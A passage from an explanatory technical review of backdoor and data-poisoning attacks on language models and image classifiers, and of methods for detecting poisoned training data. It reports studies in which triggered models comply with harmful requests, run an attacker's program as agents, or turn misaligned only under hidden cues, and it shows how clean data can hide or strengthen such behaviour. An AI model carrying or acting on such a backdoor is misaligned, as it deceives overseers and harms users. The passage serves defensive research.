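Fine-tuning gave a similar result. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the attack's success rate, which depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. The models still refused harmful requests that had no trigger or were followed by a phrase that only resembled it.

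250 examples isn't a general threshold, because producing gibberish is a simple behaviour and a more complicated one may need more. Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether a backdoor learned in early training survives the later stages that turn a language model into a safe assistant.

A backdoor planted during pretraining can still work after further training on clean data. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on web text, 0.1% of which was poisoned. They then used only clean data to train each model as an agent that operates a computer through typed commands. When a trigger appeared, the backdoor still made the agent issue a command to download and run an attacker's program. One trigger was a file path containing the word "anthropic", which could occur in ordinary work at Anthropic.

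The researchers gave each agent 32 attempts per task and counted the attack as a success if at least one attempt contained the command. With the file-path trigger, the success rate was 13.1% for the smallest model, 51.9% for the middle one and 92.7% for the largest. On ordinary command-line tasks, none of the poisoned models produced the command. The largest poisoned models scored 58.5% on general benchmarks after the first stage, compared with 58.3% for a clean model.

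The two kinds of rate aren't directly comparable, because the clean tests counted single attempts. A rate of 92.7% over 32 attempts implies at least 8% per attempt, which is still far above zero. The gap may be smaller for the other trigger, a string of rare characters. Its success rate of 10.5% over 32 attempts implies at least 0.35% per attempt, while the models produced the command in up to 0.06% of attempts at the same tasks without the trigger.

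Clean training made this backdoor more effective. Its success rate was low after the first stage of training because the models hadn't yet learned the conversation format in which the agents work. With the most effective poison, the rate reached 92.0% in the largest model after fine-tuning on clean conversations and hardly changed during two further stages of training. Hu and colleagues used about 100 million word fragments of poison in their main tests, compared with 420,000 for Souly and colleagues. But the attack on the largest model still had some success at a poisoning rate of one in 200,000, or about 500,000 fragments.

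### Clean data can create the backdoor

All these experiments gave the models plenty of clean data, so they don't show what the poison would do alone. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, tested this and found cases in which poisoned examples had almost no effect until the researchers added clean ones. They named the effect after homeopathy, whose followers believe diluting a remedy makes it stronger.

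Their main experiment uses subliminal learning, in which one model passes a trait to another through data that seems unrelated to the trait. The researchers told Qwen3 8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German words. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on 5,000 of these lists. When they gave this copy ordinary prompts, such as a request for a short story, it never answered in German.

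Next they added 100,000 clean lists, which the original model had written for users with other names or no name. The new copy answered 72% of Michael's questions in German and none of the questions from other users. Longer training doesn't explain the difference. A copy trained on the 5,000 poisoned lists alone for as many steps still never used German, and one trained on 100,000 poisoned lists reached 4% at most.

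The share of poisoned lists also mattered. In training sets of 30,000 lists, the rate of German answers was zero when the lists were all clean or all poisoned. It was highest, at 58.7%, when 30% were poisoned. A second set of runs with the same mixture reached only 36.7%, so the exact peak rate is uncertain.

Clarke and colleagues also found the effect outside subliminal learning, in a small network that recognises handwritten digits. They added a white patch to 500 pictures of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them all as 7. The training data also contained correctly labelled pictures of 5, 6, 8 and 9. The trained network classified 9.8% of new 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s as 7 when they had the patch. Adding 9,000 clean pictures of the digits 0 to 4 to the training data raised this to 60.5%. Without the patch, the figure was at most 0.3%.

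In the poisoned data, the digits 0 to 4 have both a patch and the label 7, so the network can learn to associate either their shape or the patch with that label. When trained without clean examples, it relied heavily on shape and classified 83.5% of unpatched 0s to 4s as 7. Clean examples show the same shapes with their correct labels, so only the patch reliably predicts the label 7 for these digits. Once the network has learned to use the patch, the patch also works on digits that the attacker never poisoned.

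Adding 9,000 more correctly labelled 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s instead of clean 0s to 4s lowered the figure to 6.2%, because those pictures don't break the link between the poisoned shapes and the label 7. The clean data therefore had to resemble the poisoned data in everything except the trigger and the label.

### A regression model of the effect

Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with ridge regression, a standard method that fits data while keeping the fitted numbers small. Their model treats the trait in a poisoned example, such as German, as the sum of two contributions. One, $b_{\text{task}}$, comes from the task of continuing a list, and the other, $b_{\text{trig}}$, comes from the trigger name. If $\theta$ is the full strength of the trait, and random noise is left out, training minimises

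$$n_p\,(\theta - b_{\text{task}} - b_{\text{trig}})^2 + (a + q\,n_c)\,b_{\text{task}}^2 + c\,b_{\text{trig}}^2$$

Here $n_p$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples. The first term is the error on the poisoned examples. The constants $a$ and $c$ measure how hard it is to train a change in the response to the task and to the name, respectively. The name is a small part of the prompt, so linking a large change in the response to it requires larger changes in the parameters, which makes $c$ much greater than $a$. Clean examples contain the task without the trait, so attributing the trait to the task increases the error on them. The number $q$ measures how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one, from 0 for unrelated data to 1 for the same task.

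At the minimum, the two contributions have the ratio

$$\frac{b_{\text{trig}}}{b_{\text{task}}} = \frac{a + q\,n_c}{c}$$

and the share of the trait that the model links to the trigger is

$$L = \frac{b_{\text{trig}}}{\theta} = \frac{1}{1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q\,n_c)}$$

The test questions contain the name but no lists of numbers, so only the part linked to the trigger can appear in the answers. This is why the poisoned lists seemed to have no effect on their own.

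Take $a = 50$, $c = 1{,}500$ and $n_p = 5{,}000$. Without clean data,

$$L = \frac{1}{1 + 0.3 + 30} \approx 0.03$$

and with 100,000 clean examples of the same task ($q = 1$),

$$L = \frac{1}{1 + 0.3 + 0.015} \approx 0.76$$

The contribution of the trigger rises from one thirtieth of the task's contribution to about 67 times as much. Other mixtures give the following values:

| Poisoned examples | Clean examples | Match $q$ | $L$ |
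|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 0.37 |
| 5,000 | 10,000 | 1 | 0.69 |
| 5,000 | 100,000 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 500 | 100,000 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 100,000 | 0 | – | 0.03 |

The first few thousand matching examples make most of the difference, and unrelated examples have no effect. With only 500 poisoned examples, $L$ can't exceed 0.25 however much clean data there is. The constants are illustrative and $L$ isn't a percentage of answers, so the similarity between 0.76 and the measured 72% isn't meaningful.

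Measurements inside two of the fine-tuned models support this explanation. The researchers compared each model's internal state with that of the original model, just before it began to answer. In a model trained only on poisoned lists, the state had moved slightly in the direction that represents "answer in German", both for Michael and for other users. In a model trained on the mixture, it had moved about six times as far in that direction for Michael, but for other users the change was almost unrelated to German. This backdoor, too, was therefore nearly inactive on clean inputs, although it was a direction in the model's internal state rather than a set of separate units.

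### What the regression model leaves unexplained

In the regression model, poisoned examples alone should never be enough to create a backdoor, but in the experiments they sometimes were. Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, began to answer Michael in German after training on about 50,000 poisoned lists and no clean ones, and with 200,000 it always did.

The regression model also predicts that more data of both kinds strengthens the backdoor. In another experiment, a misaligned model wrote the poisoned lists. The new model gave misaligned answers to Michael 70% of the time with 4,743 poisoned and 95,257 clean lists, but only 26% of the time with 150,000 of each, although $L$ would rise from 0.75 to 0.98 with the constants used above.

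Whether a model learns and keeps a backdoor also depends on the training method, which the formula doesn't include. Gemma 3 4B easily learned the German backdoor with AdamW, which adjusts the step size separately for each parameter. It didn't learn the backdoor with plain gradient descent, though it may have needed longer training. When the researchers adjusted all the parameters instead of only a small added set, six of nine models learned the backdoor and later lost it during the same training.

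### Conditional misalignment

Conditional misalignment follows a similar pattern, but the poisoned data often causes harm by itself, and clean data restricts where that harm appears. It builds on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a language model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it misbehave much more widely. For example, GPT-4o models trained to write insecure code also gave dangerous advice on unrelated subjects.

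Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on a mixture of this insecure code and harmless conversations. They then asked eight open questions, such as how to make money quickly. With up to 90% insecure code in the mixture, fewer than 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers and 2.1% of GPT-4.1's were misaligned, so testers who asked only ordinary questions like these would have found little wrong.

The researchers then asked the same questions with an instruction to write the answer as a Python string, a piece of text inside program code. When insecure code made up 20% of the mixture, 22.3% of GPT-4o's answers and 31.2% of GPT-4.1's were misaligned. At 90%, GPT-4.1's rate rose to 43.3%, but GPT-4o's rose only to 25.0%.

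In the experiment with poisonous fish recipes described earlier, the clean data resembled the harmful data more closely, and only the kind of dish indicated whether an answer should be harmful. When 20% of the recipes were for fish, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to 4.3% of questions about making quick money in the maritime industry and to none about making quick money in general. GPT-4.1, however, gave some misaligned answers to ordinary questions even when only 10% of the recipes were poisonous.

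Nobody chose these triggers, and they can be hard to predict. In one experiment, researchers trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code that users had requested for teaching purposes. An earlier study had found no broad misalignment after such training. But in this experiment, 7.1% of the answers were misaligned when the test questions mentioned preparing materials for a class.

A trigger can even mean the opposite of the training prompt. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 to answer personal questions as Adolf Hitler would, always with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". In nine of ten training runs, this mostly kept the persona out of answers given without the instruction. But the models often called themselves Hitler when told never to adopt unexpected characters. A search limited to the exact wording of the training data would miss such triggers.

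### Benign training afterwards

A developer who discovers the problem might continue training the model on good examples. Dubiński and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning models on insecure code alone and then on up to 10,000 harmless conversations. Afterwards, GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions. When asked to write its answer as a Python string, it gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time, about ten times as often as without that instruction. The original GPT-4o gave none.

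The condition had barely survived. The 0.41% rate is about ten answers out of 2,400 (eight questions, with 100 answers each from three training runs), and those ten came mainly from two questions. The result is more convincing because it also appeared with a second source of conversations, in GPT-4.1, and in DeepSeek-V3.1, which the researchers trained on as many as 43,000 harmless conversations.

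Fine-tuning on bad examples may shift a model's general behaviour and also teach it separate behaviour for contexts like those in the training data. Training on harmless conversations would correct the general shift directly. It would do less to correct the separate behaviour, because harmless conversations rarely contain anything like those contexts, such as a code template. Similarly, training on clean pictures leaves a unit unchanged if the unit is inactive on them.

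### When clean data confines, enables or weakens bad behaviour

Clean data confines bad behaviour to inputs with a particular cue when the poisoned examples share that cue, the clean examples lack it, and the poisoned examples alone would teach the behaviour broadly. Clarke and colleagues show this with risky financial advice, which makes Qwen3 8B misaligned in general. Some of the models had a trigger in the system prompt, either an instruction to be "a malicious, evil assistant" or a meaningless tag. The clean data consisted of general instructions and answers. The table gives the share of misaligned answers, which was 4.8% for the original model.

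| Poisoned examples | Trigger in training | Clean examples | With trigger | Without trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | None | 0 | – | 19–25% |
| 1,500 | None | 30,000 | – | 3–6% |
| 1,500 | "Malicious" instruction | 30,000 | 49–54% | 3–5% |
| 6,000 | Meaningless tag | 30,000 | 39–44% | At most 4% |

When the poisoned examples had no trigger, clean data removed the misalignment that the test could detect. When the examples had a trigger, the same clean data removed the misalignment only on prompts without the trigger, so to someone who tested only on those prompts, the misalignment would seem to be gone in both cases.

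Clean data enables bad behaviour when the model would otherwise link that behaviour to the task instead of the trigger. The clean examples then have to contradict the link with the task. Replacing all the clean number lists with general instructions reduced the rate of German answers to zero. But clean examples don't always need to match the poisoned task closely. In an experiment where the poison was answers that cheat on a stated scoring rule, training on the poison alone gave a misalignment rate of 6.7% under the training prompt. Adding the original model's honest answers to similar tasks raised the rate to 15.7%, and adding a common set of general instructions raised it to 9.7%. Testing a suspicious part of a data set alone can therefore miss its effect in the full mixture.

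This may explain why extra clean data had so little effect in Souly and colleagues' experiments. In their fine-tuning tests, they paired the poisoned examples with an equal number of harmful requests that had no trigger and were refused. The training data therefore always contained evidence that the trigger changed the response, and more clean data added little. Their poisoned examples also showed the unwanted behaviour openly, while a list of numbers carries only a faint trace of German.

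Clean data can weaken a backdoor by making poisoned examples rare in each training batch. Clarke and colleagues used batches of 128 examples. With 500 poisoned lists and 25,000 clean ones, a batch contained about 2.5 poisoned lists on average, and German answers peaked at 10% and 24% in two runs. With the same 500 poisoned lists and 200,000 clean ones, only about one batch in three contained a poisoned list, and the peaks were 0% and 2%. But with 1,500 poisoned lists, even 400,000 clean ones didn't remove the effect.

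A model can learn a backdoor even when poisoned examples are rare. Souly and colleagues spread 250 poisoned documents through as many as 260 billion word fragments of training data, so nearly all batches must have contained no poisoned documents, and the backdoor still worked. Another of their backdoors, which switched a model's output from English to German, weakened when training continued on clean data. Its success rate fell slowly over at least 1,700 further training steps, at a speed that depended on how the researchers had mixed the poison into the earlier data.

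## Finding poisoned examples before or during training

Further training on clean data often leaves a backdoor in place. A defender may therefore prefer to find the poisoned examples and delete them before training the final model. Most methods first train a throwaway network on the suspect data, then look for examples that this network treats differently from the rest.

### What the defender has

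A defender who has only the suspect data can look for examples that have unusual internal representations or that a network learns unusually fast. With a small set of examples known to be clean, the defender can also use confusion training or Prediction Shift Backdoor Detection. These clean examples don't need labels and could be, for instance, photographs the defender took. A defender can also compare the labels in the suspect data with an outside model's predictions.

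All these methods require the training data and the ability to train a network on it. Someone who has only downloaded a finished model has to test the model itself.

Two rates describe how well a method sorts the data. The detection rate is the share of poisoned examples it flags, and the false removal rate is the share of clean examples it flags.

### Outliers in the network's representations

The late layers of a network turn each input into a list of numbers, called its representation, which the last layer uses to choose a class. In a poisoned class, the network recognizes clean examples by their ordinary features and poisoned ones by the trigger, so their representations may form two separate groups.

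Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, search each class for the direction in which its representations vary most. They subtract the class average $\bar r$ from every representation $r_i$, find the direction $v$ of greatest variation, and give each example the outlier score

$$s_i = \big((r_i - \bar r)\cdot v\big)^2$$

A small group of poisoned examples far from the clean ones stretches the class along the line between the two groups, so the direction $v$ roughly follows that line and the poisoned examples get the highest scores. The defender has to guess the largest number of poisoned examples a class could contain. The defender then removes 1.5 times that many of the highest-scoring examples from every class and trains a new network on the rest.

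The method is guaranteed to work only if the groups are far enough apart. Let $\varepsilon$ be the poisoned share of the class and $\sigma^2$ an upper limit on the variance within each group in any direction. Tran and colleagues prove that the scores separate the groups if the squared distance between their averages is at least $6\sigma^2/\varepsilon$. The required distance is about $8\sigma$ with 10% poison and about $24\sigma$ with 1%, so rarer poison has to stand out much more for the guarantee to hold.

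They tested the method on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, adding 250 or 500 poisoned pictures to one class. In most runs the method missed 10 or fewer of them. The two worst results came from runs in which the network had learned the trigger least well. In one, the backdoor worked 74% of the time and the method missed 57 of 250 poisoned pictures. In the other, the backdoor worked 83% of the time and the method missed 24. The method failed when applied to the raw pixels instead of the representations.

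Removing a fixed number of pictures from every class discards many clean ones. If the defender guesses that 250 pictures are poisoned, they delete 375 from each of the ten classes, so at least 3,500 of the 3,750 deleted pictures are clean.

Activation clustering, which Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, introduced in the same month, doesn't require such a guess. It takes the outputs of the last hidden layer for all examples in a class, compresses them to about ten numbers each, and divides them into two clusters with k-means, a standard algorithm. K-means always returns two clusters, even for a clean class, so the defender still has to decide whether one of them is poison. Chen and colleagues suggest three ways to do that:

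- Train a new network without the suspect cluster, then have it classify that cluster. It should give clean examples their own label and poisoned ones the class they came from.
- Compare the sizes. A poisoned class split into a small and a large cluster, while clean classes split more evenly.
- Calculate the silhouette score, which measures how well two clusters fit the data. Poisoned classes scored 0.09 to 0.33 and clean ones 0.07 to 0.11.

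The first test was the most reliable, but it requires training another network. The size test can mislead because a clean class can split in nearly the same proportions as a poisoned one. One clean class of handwritten digits split 30 to 70, and a class of road signs in which 30% of the examples were poisoned split 29 to 71.

With 10% of each class poisoned, the clusters separated poisoned from clean digits with 99.97% accuracy, compared with 58.6% for clusters of the raw pictures. The method also found every poisoned film review in a set where the trigger was the signature "travelerthehorse". The most typical words in the smaller cluster included this signature, along with "good" and "fun", which are odd words for reviews labelled negative. A person could confirm the attack from a list of these words without reading hundreds of reviews.

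These experiments used a lot of poison and conspicuous triggers. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) points out that a subtle trigger, such as one changed pixel in a CIFAR-10 picture, may not separate poisoned pictures from clean ones well. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested spectral signatures on poisoned pictures whose representations lay close to those of the target class. For most pairs of classes, the method found none of the 100 poisoned pictures among 800, although the researchers had specified which class to search. Natural triggers can also escape detection. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, many sets of only clean pictures had higher silhouette scores than sets that included pictures with a natural trigger.

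### Examples that the network learns too quickly

*Anti-Backdoor Learning* found that networks usually learn the trigger early, so a defender can train for a few passes and flag the examples with the lowest loss. This also works for many clean-label attacks. *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) measured the loss under three such attacks and found it unusually low for the pictures containing a trigger in all three.

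Learning speed is a poor way to identify poisoned examples when the trigger is hard to learn or when the attacker changes only the labels. Xu and colleagues tested the full Anti-Backdoor Learning defence, which isolates low-loss examples and then trains the network to unlearn them, against 11 attacks on CIFAR-10. Five attacks, including two label-only attacks, still worked more than 80% of the time.

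Their own method also uses CLIP, a public model trained on 400 million pairs of pictures and texts, which can score how well a picture fits a label without any further training. An example is suspect if CLIP gives its label a very low probability or if the throwaway network has an unusually low loss on it after five passes. The first test finds false labels and the second finds clean-label poison. After this sorting, the researchers retrained the network to keep what it had learned from the clean examples and unlearn the suspect ones, and no attack worked more than 0.7% of the time. The unlearning may explain part of this result, so these success rates don't measure how accurate the sorting was.

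CLIP doesn't need to be good at the task, since the defence worked even with a version that classified only 7.5% of pictures correctly. But it does need some training relevant to the subject, and a defender whose data consists of numerical descriptions of malware may not find a comparable model.

### Training a model to recognise poison

The methods so far mostly inspect a network trained in the ordinary way. A defender who controls training can instead build a network that is good at recognising poisoned examples and bad at everything else.

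HARVEY, a method by Zhao and Wressnegger (2025), in *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, does this without any clean data. It measures how well a network has learned an example with the loss $C\,(1 - p)$, where $p$ is the probability the network gives to the example's label and $C$ is a constant. The method has four stages:

1. Train a network on all the data for 20 passes. Treat the half with the lowest loss as poisoned for now and the other half as clean.
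2. Train a new reference model on the suspect half and make it unlearn the rest. Then sort all the data again, counting an example as poisoned if its loss is below $C/2$, which means that the model gives its label a probability above one half. Continue training on the half of the suspect examples with the lowest loss, and repeat.
3. Rescue clean examples from the final suspect set. By now the reference model favours the target class so strongly that many clean examples of that class look poisoned. The reference model from the first round still knows something about ordinary pictures, so it can pick them out.
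4. Train the final model on everything that now counts as clean.

The first split can be very rough. If 10% of the data is poisoned and most of the poisoned examples land in the suspect half, they make up nearly 20% of that half, and a model trained on it learns the trigger more strongly. Each round makes the next split more accurate, and in the researchers' example the sorting became stable after about ten rounds.

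HARVEY detected at least 98.5% of the poison in tests of six attacks on two image datasets. The final models had attack success rates below 2% and accuracy close to that of undefended models. HARVEY also removed many clean examples, which made up between 17% and 50% of the images it removed from CIFAR-10. Most of these tests used 10% poison, so they provide little evidence of how well the method would start with 0.1%.

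Confusion training uses a small clean set to make the network forget the normal task. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples*, first train a network normally on the suspect data. They then continue training on two batches at a time, one from the suspect data and one from the clean set with random wrong labels. The combined loss is

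$$\frac{\mathcal{L}_{\text{suspect}} + (\lambda - 1)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{confusion}}}{\lambda}$$

where a large $\lambda$ gives the wrongly labelled batch most of the weight. The wrong labels change at every step, so the network can't memorise them. They destroy the link between ordinary features and labels, but the clean set contains no triggers, so the link between the trigger and the target class survives. At the end, the defender flags every training example whose label the network still predicts. In practice, Qi and colleagues repeat the procedure several times, each time dropping the examples with the highest loss, so that the remaining data contains a growing share of poison.

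One comparison of confusion training with older methods covered 11 attacks on CIFAR-10, each using as little poison as possible while still working. Activation clustering found no poison in six of the attacks. Spectral signatures found between 1% and 100% of the poison, depending on the attack. Confusion training, which used 2,000 clean pictures, found at least 96% of the poison in every attack and wrongly removed at most 3.5% of the clean data.

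Three of these attacks were designed to defeat outlier tests. They leave the correct label on some of the pictures that contain the trigger, so the trigger alone no longer decides the class, and the network represents poisoned and clean pictures more similarly. The researchers also tried using rotation of the picture as the trigger, with no added pattern. Confusion training found 84% of those poisoned pictures, and after retraining the attack succeeded 7.2% of the time.

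The method also worked on malware. Against the clean-label attack by Severi and colleagues on the EMBER data, described earlier, it found 99.9% of the poisoned files when the attacker could change any feature and 99.8% when the attacker could change only those editable in real programs. The backdoor's success rate fell to zero, from 84% in the first case and 62% in the second, while accuracy fell from about 99.1% to 98.8%. With 1% of the files poisoned, this means the method missed about 6 to 12 of 6,000 poisoned files and removed nearly 18,000 clean ones.

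Confusion training is sensitive to the network design and the number of clean pictures. It was unstable with two of the four designs the researchers tried. With only 250 clean pictures, its false removal rate on CIFAR-10 rose as high as 21%.

### Prediction Shift Backdoor Detection

A defender can also leave the training unchanged and disturb the finished network to see which predictions stay the same. In Prediction Shift Backdoor Detection (PSBD), Li and colleagues, whose term "neuron bias" came up earlier, do this with dropout, which randomly switches off some of a network's units. Engineers normally use dropout only during training, to stop the network from relying too much on any one unit. PSBD trains the network on the suspect data, then turns dropout on when the network is classifying.

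A prediction shift occurs when dropout changes the predicted class. The researchers classify each example once without dropout and $k = 3$ times with it. For a data set $D$, the shift ratio is the share of dropout runs in which the class changes:

$$\sigma(D) = \frac{1}{k\,|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathbb{1}\big[\hat y_i(x) \neq \hat y(x)\big]$$

Here $\hat y(x)$ is the class predicted without dropout, $\hat y_i(x)$ is the class predicted in run $i$ with dropout, and the bracket is 1 if the two classes differ and 0 otherwise.

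As the dropout rate rises, more clean predictions change. In tests on CIFAR-10 with the BadNets attack and with WaNet, which slightly warps the whole picture, about 80% of clean predictions changed at a suitable dropout rate, nearly all of them to the target class. Predictions for pictures with the trigger hardly changed. In a network trained on clean data, predictions changed at similar rates for pictures with and without the trigger, and about 60% of the training pictures whose predictions changed moved to one class. Because a shift towards one class can happen without a backdoor, the sign of poisoning is the difference in how often predictions change for pictures with and without the trigger.

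Some clean examples keep their class but with much less confidence, so PSBD scores the loss of confidence instead of counting changes. If $c$ is the class predicted without dropout, the prediction shift uncertainty is

$$u(x) = P_c(x) - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} P_c^{(i)}(x)$$

where $P_c(x)$ is the probability of class $c$ without dropout and $P_c^{(i)}(x)$ is its probability in run $i$ with dropout. Suppose a clean picture has a probability of 0.98 without dropout and 0.10, 0.25 and 0.04 with it. Its score is 0.98 − 0.13 = 0.85. A poisoned picture with 0.99 without dropout and 0.97, 0.99 and 0.98 with it scores 0.01. Low scores are suspicious.

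The right dropout rate differs between networks, and the defender can't look for it directly without knowing which examples are poisoned. PSBD uses a set of clean, unlabelled pictures, 5% the size of the training set, as a reference. It chooses the rate at which these pictures' shift ratio is near 0.8 and furthest above that of the whole training set. The training set's ratio is lower because poisoned examples shift less often under dropout. If 10% of the training data is poison that never shifts and the rest shifts 80% of the time, the training set's ratio is 0.72, a gap of 0.08. With 1% poison, the gap is only 0.008, which random variation could easily hide.

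Finally, PSBD flags every training example that scores below the 25th percentile of the clean reference pictures. If clean training pictures scored exactly like the reference pictures, the method would discard a quarter of them, even from a data set without any poison.

Li and colleagues tested seven attacks on CIFAR-10, GTSRB (German traffic signs) and Tiny ImageNet (100,000 pictures in 200 classes). Six attacks poisoned 10% of the data, and the other poisoned 1% or 2%. The table gives averages over the seven attacks, and the last column shows whichever older method had the highest detection rate.

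| Data | PSBD: poison detected | PSBD: clean removed | Best older method: poison detected | Best older method: clean removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.4% | 13.6% | 92.3% | 40.6% |
| GTSRB | 95.5% | 19.2% | 61.4% | 9.9% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 92.9% | 12.1% | 73.4% | 16.7% |

PSBD's weakest single result was 83.9%, for a clean-label attack on Tiny ImageNet. When the six larger attacks poisoned 5% of the data instead of 10%, PSBD's averages changed by at most about two percentage points.

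In an extra test, an attacker who knew about PSBD and controlled the training made clean pictures resist dropout too. PSBD set a higher dropout rate for the altered network and still detected at least 96.7% of the poisoned pictures.

Spectral signatures did no better in this comparison than deleting pictures at random. On CIFAR-10 the method removed 44% of the poison and 46% of the clean data. Li and colleagues suspect that it has trouble with large or complex triggers, but the amount of poison may be a better explanation. When 10% of all the data is poisoned and given one label, poison makes up slightly more than half of the target class. The class average is then about midway between the poisoned and clean examples, so both get similar outlier scores. At 5% poison, about a third of the class, the method found 82% to 98% of the poison in the same six attacks, though it still discarded nearly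 half of the clean data. The theory behind spectral signatures assumes that poison makes up less than half of a class, so the results at 10% are a poor guide to how well the method works against smaller attacks.

### Neuron bias as an explanation

The researchers suggest that predictions shift because of neuron bias, meaning that training creates paths through the network that favour the features of certain classes. Normally a clean picture has enough distinctive features to reach the correct class anyway. Dropout removes many of these features, and the picture then follows the favoured path, which in a backdoored network usually leads to the target class. The trigger has a particularly strong path of its own to that class, so the prediction for a triggered picture stays the same.

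As evidence, they compared the outputs of the last convolutional layer for a clean picture and for the same picture with the BadNets trigger. Without dropout, the two sets of outputs had little in common. With dropout, the outputs were almost identical. A comparison using the WaNet attack gave a similar result.

This comparison is too weak to confirm the researchers' explanation, although they regard it as confirmation. Two pictures that the network assigns to the same class, whatever the reason, are likely to produce similar outputs in its last layers. The comparison shows that the clean picture came to resemble the triggered one inside the network, but not that a favoured path caused this. Testing the cause would require identifying such a path, blocking it and checking whether the shift disappears.

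The pattern was also weaker on Tiny ImageNet. Clean predictions still changed, but most moved to a class other than the target class, and they drifted less strongly towards any one class. Li and colleagues attribute this to the network not having learned the harder task well enough to form stable paths. PSBD still worked there because it only requires clean predictions to be less stable than poisoned ones, whichever class they move to. The method can therefore be useful even if the hypothesis is wrong, but without a confirmed explanation it is hard to predict where it will fail. The researchers acknowledge that the method has little theoretical support and that they didn't test it on vision transformers, a newer type of network.

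### A cleaning decision

Suppose 500 of the 50,000 examples in a data set are poisoned. A method with a detection rate of 95% and a false removal rate of 5% finds 475 of the poisoned examples and misses 25. It also discards 5% of the 49,500 clean examples, or 2,475. Of the 2,950 examples it flags, only about one in six is poisoned.

Published results suggest how much these numbers can vary. The next table takes rates measured on CIFAR-10 and applies them to the same data set. The rates are for an attack that was designed to defeat outlier tests and mixes a faint second image into each poisoned picture.

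| Method | Poisoned examples left | Clean examples discarded |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 196 | 7,178 |
| PSBD | 9 | 9,108 |
| Confusion training, 2,000 clean pictures | 19 | 1,733 |
| Confusion training, 250 clean pictures | 37 | 10,593 |

The first two rows come from Li and colleagues, who poisoned 500 of 50,000 pictures. The other two come from Qi and colleagues, who appear to have poisoned fewer, so the comparison is approximate.

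Whether an attack still works with 25 poisoned examples left depends on the attack. In several experiments, about that many were too few. Tran and colleagues' method left 24 poisoned pictures, and the new network put 0.2% of triggered pictures in the target class, compared with 0.1% for a network trained on clean data. In one HARVEY test, detecting 99.5% of the 5,000 poisoned pictures left 25, and the attack succeeded 0.3% of the time.

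Removing most of the poison can leave a backdoor partly working. Qi and colleagues tested a detector that looks for unnatural patterns in a picture's frequencies against an attack that blends a faint image into pictures. The detector found 90.7% of the poison, but the attack still worked 33.7% of the time after retraining, compared with about 2% when other methods found all the poison. The detector may have missed only about 14 poisoned pictures. Elsewhere in the paper, the researchers poisoned 0.3% of the data for this attack, which would be 150 pictures, and finding 136 of them would give the 90.7% rate.

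No fixed number of poisoned examples is therefore safe. In language models, too, the number a backdoor needs depends on the behaviour it triggers, and a larger share of clean data can strengthen some backdoors.

The 475 poisoned examples the method found can help locate the 25 it missed. If a person looks through the flagged examples and recognises a common patch, phrase or feature, a simple search for it may find the rest. The same feature can also be the cue in a matched-pair test of the retrained model. Running the detector again is less promising, because it has already missed the remaining poison once, that poison is now rarer, and a second pass would remove another 5% or so of the clean data.

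Losing the 2,475 clean examples may do more harm than losing 5% at random, which would rarely hurt a large data set. After confusion training discarded about 20% of CIFAR-10, the final networks were still nearly 92% accurate. But poison detectors flag unusual examples, and these can be rare but legitimate. Suppose a malware family has 20 files in the training data and the method removes 15 of them. Overall accuracy would hardly change, but a malware detector trained on the remaining data might miss most of that family. In that case, removing the backdoor would have biased the detector toward benign verdicts.

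Before deleting anything, the defender can therefore count the flagged examples by class, family and source. A person should review any group that would lose far more than 5% of its examples. If only the label is wrong, the defender can correct it and keep the example. Chen and colleagues repaired their digit classifier this way, training it for 14 more passes over the corrected examples instead of retraining from scratch with 80 passes over the full data.

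### Screening text for language models

Some of these methods also work on text if each example has a label from a short list, as the film reviews did. Researchers have also extended spectral signatures to models that process program code. In *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025), every attack worked 100% of the time, even with only 1% of the data poisoned. A chatbot's fine-tuning data is harder to sort because its examples are questions with free-form answers, so there are no classes to search for a second group. Li and colleagues leave extending PSBD to language for future work.

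Developers can instead screen the content of such data, using lists of forbidden words or another language model as a judge. This finds openly harmful examples but fails when no single example is objectionable, as when a model learned to answer in German from training on lists of numbers.

Cho, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data*, found the same weakness with stories and program code written by a biased model, which can pass a safety screen and still bias models trained on them. They removed every text that mentioned the social group in question, even indirectly, and fine-tuned three open models on the rest. They then asked questions whose only correct answer was "unknown" and measured how often the models chose the stereotyped group instead. The three models' bias scores, which have a maximum of 100, rose by an average of 25, 20 and 16 points after training on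 stories, and by 16, 3 and 6 points after training on code. These figures use the highest score reached at any stage of training, so a model taken from an arbitrary stage would probably show a smaller effect.

Checking examples one by one can miss this. Suppose a biased writer raises some measurable property of a text by a twentieth of a standard deviation. A single text then reveals almost nothing, but the average of 3,700 texts, the largest number of stories in any of these data sets, would lie about three standard errors above the average for clean text. Fine-tuning can add up such small signals in much the same way, so the defender has to add them up too, by comparing whole data sets.

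Cho and colleagues suggest a score that might make this possible. It rests on an approximation for the probability that a language model gives a response $r$ to a prompt $p$ under a standing instruction $s$:

$$\log P(r \mid p, s) \approx \langle \psi(s), \phi(p, r)\rangle$$

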